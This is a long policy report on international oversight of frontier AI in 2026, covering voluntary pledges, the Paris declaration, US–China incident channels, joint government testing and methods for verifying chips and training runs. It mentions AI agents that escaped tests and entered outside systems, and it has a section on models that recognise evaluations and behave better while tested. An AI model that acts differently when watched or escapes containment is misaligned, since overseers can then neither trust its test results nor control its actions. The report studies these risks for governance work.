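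About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter on 13 October that focused on containment, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually be public. They also want developers to keep frontier models entirely off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They argued that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough.

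Containment is a promising subject for a first standard because inspectors could check much of it with existing methods. It is easier to find out whether a test computer is connected to the internet than whether a model could help build a weapon. One drawback is that many useful agents need the internet to do their work, so a developer cannot test them fully without it. The scientists' word "initially" leaves open when a model could be connected and who would decide.

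Some people think a new body is unnecessary. Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology policy, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act barely covers models that developers use only in laboratories outside the EU.

The incidents also changed how companies behaved. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, although no pledge or agreement required it to. Companies will sometimes stop when a danger is visible and embarrassing. That is encouraging, but rivals and governments cannot plan around a pause that a company can start and end on its own.

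### Auditors and evaluators of the companies' choosing

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators judge whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would oversee the findings. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

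Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow set of questions and publish a favourable report, while another could pay for a thorough examination, and both could claim to have met the same commitment. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but her criticism is correct. The Gujarat results also suggest that developers should not choose their own auditors.

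Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal tests, where the summer's incidents began, while an auditor who visits once a year sees mostly documents.

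The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two of its own inspectors at most nuclear power plants, and it reassigns them after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The law gives these inspectors access. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would also be present every day, but only at the company's invitation. How much they achieve will probably depend on their contracts, especially on whether the company can dismiss them and whether they may report a danger to a government without the company's permission.

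### A binding treaty with wide exceptions

Governments have one binding agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention had 11 countries and the EU as signatories when Canada signed in February 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden.

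The parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and consider whether to ban some uses. But these duties apply fully only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national security activities or most research and development.

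Each party to the convention sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of all the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A government could therefore comply while a developer in its territory trained frontier models with no outside checks. The convention may still help people harmed by a court's or welfare office's use of AI, which is closer to its purpose than checking how frontier models are trained. On whether to begin with voluntary rules, it mainly confirms Abbott and colleagues' point that a binding rule can require little.

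### The thresholds that governments never set

At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments planned to define the levels of risk that would require an international response at their next summit, in Paris, but they did not. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, describes how France renamed the meeting an "Action Summit" and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), covers access to AI, jobs, energy and open markets. It calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy but sets no risk thresholds.

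About sixty countries signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted more substance and said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. Both countries refused even though the organisers had removed almost everything that could bind anyone, whereas defenders of soft law expect states to sign weaker texts more readily.

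The United States has since opposed even a scientific body. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess research on AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. Neither covers military AI or has the power to examine a company or judge a state. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel may still be useful, as expert assessments were under the Montreal Protocol, but no procedure turns its findings into obligations.

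In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. He stressed sharing the technology with poorer countries as well as coordinating rules, but did not propose inspections. President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The organisation could attract countries that want help with AI more than limits on it, as the IAEA did with nuclear technology in the 1950s. Western governments have so far built on other forums. Neither the September call for an international institution nor the Paris declaration of November mentions the Chinese proposal.

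### From an institution to a "cooperation mechanism"

The leaders of Norway and Finland initiated the September call. The copy that Finland's president published on 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Press counts vary slightly, partly because the statement stayed open to new signatures and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries represented include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

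The institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, so that governments would have an agreed occasion to meet before an accident forced them to. But the signatories asked UN members only to "explore creating" such an institution, and did not suggest what the thresholds should be or who would measure them.

The leaders' request to companies is also ambiguous. They want developers to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before deployment and independent evaluation. "Mandatory" could mean that a company requires its staff to do the testing, or that the company itself is required to do it, which only a government can impose. The leaders may have chosen the word because they could not agree on which they meant.

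Canadian prime minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to coordinate financial regulators, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Governments could create a similar board for AI without a treaty, but like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), it would depend on members writing its recommendations into their own laws.

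On 9 November, seven weeks after the September call, President Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris declaration. About fifty people took part in person or by video, including the American treasury secretary and officials from the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The French presidency described the declaration as the first to gather company commitments for a coordinated international response. The Seoul pledge arguably did this earlier, but only companies signed it, whereas both states and companies signed the Paris declaration.

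The two published copies of the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and its urgent priorities include transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil society organisations. It also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities. The change could reflect a late agreement or a drafting error. The operative commitments in both versions give nobody a right to inspect.

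Those commitments go further than the September call. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. That last promise responds to the summer's incidents. The signatories will also publish their non-sensitive test results in a common format and collect them in a public repository. This would help the outside researchers who now have to grade companies on whatever the companies choose to disclose. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers.

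Other parts are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with their existing arrangements. A company could cite that wording to refuse an evaluator it had never admitted before. The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reports, rather than commit to the institution in the September call. France, Britain and Japan, which had not signed the earlier call, may have found this easier to accept. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

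The declaration's strongest commitment is to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the most important national authority is the American government, which did not sign. American officials could recognise a weak standard, or none, and the companies would still comply at home. Regulators in signatory countries could set stricter standards, but only for companies that operate there.

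Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement had no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the text but that such promises had not worked before without regulators to follow them up. Canada's record is mixed, since the government that signed the declaration has also announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies on data centre noise and pollution.

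BetaKit pointed out that Google and Meta also stayed away. They had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies to sign both pledges. Companies can choose among overlapping pledges, so a customer who hears that a developer has "signed a safety commitment" has to find out which one.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. He added that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

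His administration has nevertheless imposed strict controls when it saw a threat to national security. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to Newsday. A few days later, at the G7 summit in Évian, Macron welcomed the sign that American officials considered such models dangerous but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist". Altman said there that countries needed an international forum to agree on rules. The American government was evidently willing to restrict its own companies, but it objected to sharing the decision with other countries.

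The United States also cooperates on its own terms. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners on the security of AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the September call, also signed this declaration, as did Britain and Japan. The group currently aims to secure supply, but its members hold chips, energy and investment that others want, so a later American government could turn it into a club with safety standards.

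After their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that they had not explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

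A channel could be valuable even if the two governments don't trust each other. Suppose AI agents from an American company escaped a test and entered the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. A call from Washington might not convince them that the intrusion was an accident, but it would probably be better than silence, especially if American officials could supply records showing where the agents came from and that the company had stopped them.

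Four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed on a channel but had not publicly defined what it was for. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, a binding agreement that governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, shows what a fuller agreement needs. It specifies which facilities it covers and what a state must report, including the time, place and likely cause of an accident and the expected spread of radioactive material. An AI version would have to cover details such as which systems the agents entered, whether the agents are still running and whether anyone has copied the model.

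At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as EconoTimes relays it, describes no safety mechanism that the two leaders agreed on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

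China has supported international rules but has given up little for them so far. It signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration, and Xi has not said whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre. China may be able to avoid that decision because Washington does not accept inspection, just as other doubtful governments avoided a decision on the biological weapons protocol when Washington rejected it. We should therefore not assume that China would accept inspection if Washington did.

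### What hardened and what eroded

The table lists the main commitments. For almost all of them, the penalty for a breach is damage to reputation, and in most cases nobody outside the company or government has a duty to check compliance.

| Step | Main promise | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety policy; stop if risks pass the company's own limit | Nobody officially; researchers grade the policies | Reputation |
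| G7 code and OECD reports, 2023–25 | Answer common questions about safety practices | The OECD publishes answers without auditing them | Reputation |
| Anthropic's revised policy, 2026 | Publish safety plans and risk reports; no unconditional pause | Mostly the company; the public can read the reports | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Let outsiders work inside the company | The evaluators, on terms the company agrees to | Evaluators may object or leave |
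| White House accord, 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee | Auditors, with no rules on who qualifies | Reputation; no formal penalty |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Keep AI consistent with human rights | National bodies; other parties read reports | Criticism from other parties |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Assess the science and discuss policy | No conduct to check | None |
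| September call, 2026 | Explore an institution for standards and verification | Nobody | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | Warn the other side of serious incidents | Each government judges the other | Loss of trust, perhaps retaliation |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | Common evaluation, incident reports, means of shutdown | National authorities and independent evaluators, mostly still unnamed | No sanctions |

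Promises to publish information have lasted better than promises to stop. Companies mostly wrote the safety policies they had promised at Seoul, and California turned the practice into law. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause when it feared falling behind, and governments never set the thresholds for when to stop. Downs and his colleagues would expect roughly this pattern, but the evidence is limited to one clear case of a pledge becoming law and one prominent case of a withdrawn pledge. California might also have passed its law without the Seoul summit.

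National and regional authorities also made nearly all of the voluntary pledges that are now binding into law. California can fine a developer and the European Commission can restrict a model, but no international body has gained any power over companies or countries. Voluntary pledges seem to become binding only where a legislature is willing to adopt them. In the United States, only individual states have done so thus far, and the federal government could override their laws.

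The incidents of 2026 made companies and governments move faster. Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, companies had agreed to embedded evaluators and outside auditors, the United States and China had agreed on a channel, and more than twenty countries had signed at least one statement on controlling frontier AI. Some of this had begun earlier, and Macron and Altman were already asking for international rules in June. The promises also shifted towards containment, internal use and early warning. But the incidents did not persuade the American government to accept international oversight, and they produced no binding international rule. Chatham House's warning that soft law can help states avoid legal obligations may apply here.

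The leading governments have two chances to go further. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement on AI. Neither is likely to produce a treaty with inspectors. An agreed list of incidents that countries must report by a set deadline would be more realistic, because the United States and China have already accepted that they should warn each other.

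## Technical trials of AI testing and inspection

If governments created an AI inspectorate tomorrow, its staff could visit declared data centres, count the chips and run published tests on any model a developer gave them. They could not yet prove how the developer had trained that model, or that a model which passed their tests would behave the same way after release. Government institutes have practised testing models together since 2024, but they have had far less practice at inspecting compute, and many of the proposed methods have not been tried.

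### Three joint exercises

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes that several of them had set up to test AI models. The network now has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

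The network has published three joint exercises. In November 2024, members tested common methods on an open model from Meta. In February 2025, they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises it in *International joint testing exercise*. The United States is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise, although the third used some software from the US institute.

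In the third exercise, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, and tested two models in nine languages. Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human raters reviewed those judgements.

One AI judge disagreed with the human raters in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one example from the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the AI judges classed as harmless a task that told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded its response as an outright refusal.

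The AI judges were usually too lenient, which would matter if a rule set a pass mark. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 40 per cent of tasks and the judge misses a quarter of those cases. The reported rate would be 30 per cent, and the model would pass if the limit were 35 per cent. Human raters need clear rules too. For example, they have to agree beforehand whether an agent passes if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

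Britain led the part on hacking. Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open models on 40 professional-level exercises and 79 easier ones. The teams began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each varied different ones. The choice of exercises affected the success rate more than anything else the teams changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly helped. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the teams may have underestimated what the models could do.

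One model became less accurate when the teams raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random. It is Model E in the full report but Model F in UK AISI's summary. The mistake does little harm in an exercise about methods, but a regulator who relied on the incorrect document could block the wrong model.

The teams divided the work, so we learn more from this exercise about settings than about how much competent teams disagree. The summary does not compare the three teams' scores on the settings they shared, but it cites a finding from the earlier exercises that small changes in method can greatly change the results.

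### Tests that others can repeat

A developer whose model fails a test will probably dispute the result, and a rival government will be suspicious if it passes. Either disagreement is easier to settle if another laboratory can repeat the test and get nearly the same result. Chemists check whether their methods are this reliable by sending identical samples to many laboratories. The AI institutes could do the same by giving several teams the same model, written method and budget, and having each team record its result before seeing the others'. This would not need a treaty, and the results would show standards bodies how much error to allow for.

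In 2026 the network's members completed their first guidance on good practice, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to make results comparable, bring out what a model can do and decide what records to keep. A standards committee could adopt much of it.

But publishing everything would spoil some tests, because developers could train their models on the questions, even by accident. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons. An inspectorate could publish its method and some sample questions, and share a secret set only with accredited laboratories.

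Many countries would still be unable to repeat a test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. In the third exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document records Kenya running a model. The published records show only who did what, so Kenya may have been able to run one. Most countries, however, have no such institute. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need the freedom to reach their own judgement, the means to run and repeat tests, and lasting support. A shared computing centre open to all members would probably help poorer countries more than extra seats on committees.

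### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Drawing on other people's research, Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's internal data and training logs does not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

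Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of tests (0.2 × 0.1). Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10 per cent.

The institutes recommend realistic tasks and tools, partly so that models are less likely to detect a simulation, but a test environment that resembles the real internet is harder to seal off. Inspectors could also compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but those records contain customers' private information. For now, a standard should treat a good test result as one piece of evidence, and a regulator should keep the power to reassess a model after release.

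### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes many chips, a lot of electricity and a large building, all of which are easier to inspect than the model's behaviour. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations needs

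10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

That rate is about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An inspector might not know how efficiently the developer used its chips. If each chip sustained between 3 and 5 × 10^14 operations a second, the same equipment would perform between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Inspectors could therefore tell a run of 10^26 operations from one of 10^25, but could not prove that a developer had exceeded a limit by 10 per cent.

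The electricity company would also notice this run, which needs about 40 megawatts if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling compute by readiness, and lists rough power monitoring as usable now. But a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run, so power monitoring could raise false alarms, and nobody has published how often it would.

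A chip registry would work like a vehicle registry. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier, and the chip's owners would report when they sold, moved or destroyed it. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, so a registry could begin with those factories. Owners would also have to declare the chips they already had when the registry began.

Inspectors could check a chip's rough location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Researchers cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and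 would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the check only locates the secret code that the chip uses to answer, so the chip has to protect that code from being copied.

### Visiting the data centre

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips on a registry are missing from their declared sites, and that inspectors look for 300 chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. This assumes that the owner cannot predict which chips will be chosen, bring in replacements in time or fake an identifier.

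The sample of 300 works almost as well for a million chips as for 29,000, but a missing 1 per cent is much more dangerous in the larger fleet. It would amount to 10,000 chips instead of 290, enough to complete the run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. To detect a missing 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips. They would also need repair records, since a missing chip may be out for repair.

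A 95 per cent chance of detection is well above the 50 per cent needed in the earlier model of compliance when the temptation to cheat was large, but it applies only to registered chips. To find a secret data centre, governments would have to rely on trade records, electricity data, satellite or infrared images, and intelligence, none of which gives a comparable probability.

On-site visits need no new technology, though they take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to auditing research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the most demanding checks, those meant to catch a host that actively deceives inspectors, are not yet feasible. Inspectors would learn how many chips a site has, how it is laid out and perhaps how it is guarded, but they would not need to see any model. Countries could therefore rehearse such visits fairly safely, as they did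 at chemical plants before the chemical weapons treaty. No government has publicly reported a trial inspection of a rival's data centre.

### Checking what the chips did

Even with a complete count of chips, inspectors would not know whether a developer had used them for a permitted purpose. One way to find out is to repeat part of the training. Jia and others worked out the basic method, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulation.

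During training, software built into the chips would regularly save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it where the developer could not rewrite it. Inspectors would later choose a few stretches of training at random. The developer would hand over the saved weights, data and settings for each stretch, and a trusted computer would repeat the training. If the result matched the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences, the record for that stretch would be genuine.

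Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 stretches and falsifies 100 of them. If inspectors repeat 30 stretches chosen at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch (1 − 0.9^30). Repeating them would take 3 per cent of the original computing, or about 870 chips for 100 days in the run described above. If the developer falsified only 10 stretches, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

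This check could confirm that a declared run took place as described. To rule out undeclared runs, inspectors would have to match the declared work against all the time the chips were available. The method also requires developers to reveal more secrets than any of the other methods. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but Shavit found them too inefficient for this. He suggested instead that the two sides agree on a neutral computing cluster. Both would have to trust its security, because it would hold the weights and data that developers guard most closely.

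In hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report on the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can do this, and companies already use such reports to protect data on rented computers. A developer could use them to prove that it ran a particular safety test and what the result was, without revealing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the existing versions could not cover work spread over many chips, which rules out frontier training. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into a similar protected area on Intel's processors, and a government that owned the building housing the chips would have years to attack them. China might not accept a report whose reliability depends on an American company, and the United States would have the same objection to a Chinese chip.

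Some engineers want to build a meter into each chip to count its operations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. One proposed design adds 10,000 small security circuits of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which would take up at most 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has a working prototype. According to estimates in the same review, development would take between 18 months and four years, and the new chips would then take four years to spread. If work began in early 2027, inspectors could not rely on such meters before mid-2032, and perhaps not until 2035. Some versions would also let an outside authority switch the chips off, which would make many states unwilling to buy them.

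Network monitoring tracks the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Devices on the cables could record how much data passes between parts of a building, and when. Inspectors could then compare these records with the work the developer declared. Cloud companies already collect similar records for billing. In one set of tests, software that combined such records with data on power and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy.

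Nobody was trying to hide anything in those tests. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs, and that the software is wrong about 5 per cent of both the training runs and the other jobs. It would identify 19 of the 20 runs but also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. Inspectors could use it to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone. Traffic is also becoming a weaker clue, because newer training methods need less communication. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

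The table separates the tools that exist from those that engineers still have to develop.

| Method | Already in use or demonstrated | Not yet available | What the host reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and location checks | Trade records | Shared registry; location checks at scale | Number and location of chips |
| On-site inspection | Visits, power meters, random counts | Reliable ways to catch a deceptive host | Size and layout of the site |
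| Re-running training | Basic method on small models | Secure procedure for frontier models; a neutral cluster | Weights, data and training methods |
| Hardware attestation | Signed reports from single chips | Reports covering thousands of chips; secure meters | Little, if the protection works |
| Network monitoring | Traffic records; software tested on cooperative users | Devices both sides trust; tests against deception | Timing and volume of work, or content if inspectors copy it |

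The methods that are ready mostly help inspectors find and count equipment. To check whether rivals are keeping to an agreed limit on training, inspectors would need the methods in the third column. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sensibly argues that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than prevent it. The review also warns that governments may have limited time to act, because chips are easier to control while a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. A chip registry would be a good place to start, since each year of unrecorded sales makes it harder to build.

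### Material to weigh and capability to judge

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium, because each chip is a separate object that can carry its own number.

The comparison between nuclear material and AI chips is weaker when inspectors need to judge danger as well as count. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but better training methods let developers build a more capable model with the same number of computing operations. Highly enriched uranium also has few civilian uses, while the same chips can train a model for medical research or for cyberattacks. Inspectors also cannot detect the theft of a model by counting if the thief takes only a copy.

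Measured capability also depends partly on the skill of the testers. An AI inspectorate would therefore need evaluators as well as staff who count chips. Other states could check the chip counts for themselves, but the evaluators would often have to offer something closer to expert opinion and report their uncertainty and any disagreement among them. States will probably be less willing to accept automatic penalties based on such opinions.

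### Compute, capability or perplexity

A compute threshold is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it goes out of date quickly. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, the largest training run in about 20 months will use ten times as much compute as a threshold set at today's largest run. Some researchers have suggested that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it regularly.

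Developers can also make a model more capable without any single training run exceeding the limit. They can train an existing model further, have it learn from a larger one, enlarge it, or let it do more computing when it answers a question. Regulators could count all the computing behind a model, but they would then depend heavily on the developer's records. The EU's law and the American reporting order of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, both relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

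Capability thresholds avoid these problems but need tests of the kind that the institutes are still learning to run. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed another measure on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the usual score is

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

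A lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7 (e^0.99), which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about two.

On OpenAI's main set of text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI says major new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared at scores below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

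The company's leaders took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. But Pachocki's essay set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

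Perplexity has two advantages for an inspectorate. It reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Perplexity is also easy to reproduce, because two teams testing the same model on the same text should get almost the same number, without a human or AI judge.

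The scores that companies now calculate are not comparable, though, because developers use different texts and divide them into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total score of 175. One developer divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, while the other divides it into 350 tokens and scores 0.50. A limit of 0.60 per token would stop only the second developer. Dividing the total by the number of characters would give both models 0.175 and remove this particular distortion.

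A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Pachocki himself lists this weakness, according to Mint's *Explained*. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

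Perplexity could supplement a rule that uses compute to decide which developers must test their models and capability to decide what happens next. If a model's perplexity fell below an agreed level during training, the developer would have to pause for closer testing. Developers would also have to repeat the capability tests after any major further training. Before governments write perplexity into a rule, one of the network's institutes could score models from several companies on a text it keeps secret and compare the ranking with their capability test results. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, but has not proposed a specific measure.

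## Designs proposed for an international AI body

Researchers have been publishing designs for an international AI body since at least 2018, when there were few agreed ways to test a model and nobody had proposed counting chips. Most of the designs would eventually include common rules, some checks on compliance, and consequences for breaking the rules. They differ mainly on what governments would get for joining and how much would have to be in place at the start.

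### Starting small, or splitting the work

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed the lightest design in 2018. Their organisation would begin as an informal forum where governments discuss AI policy and agree on non-binding standards. In a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they postpone more concrete steps until the idea has enough international support. A government could join such a body at little risk, but members would still have to agree on who inspects, who pays and what happens to a member that ignores the standards. Governments also have more places to discuss AI than in 2018, so a forum alone would add less today.

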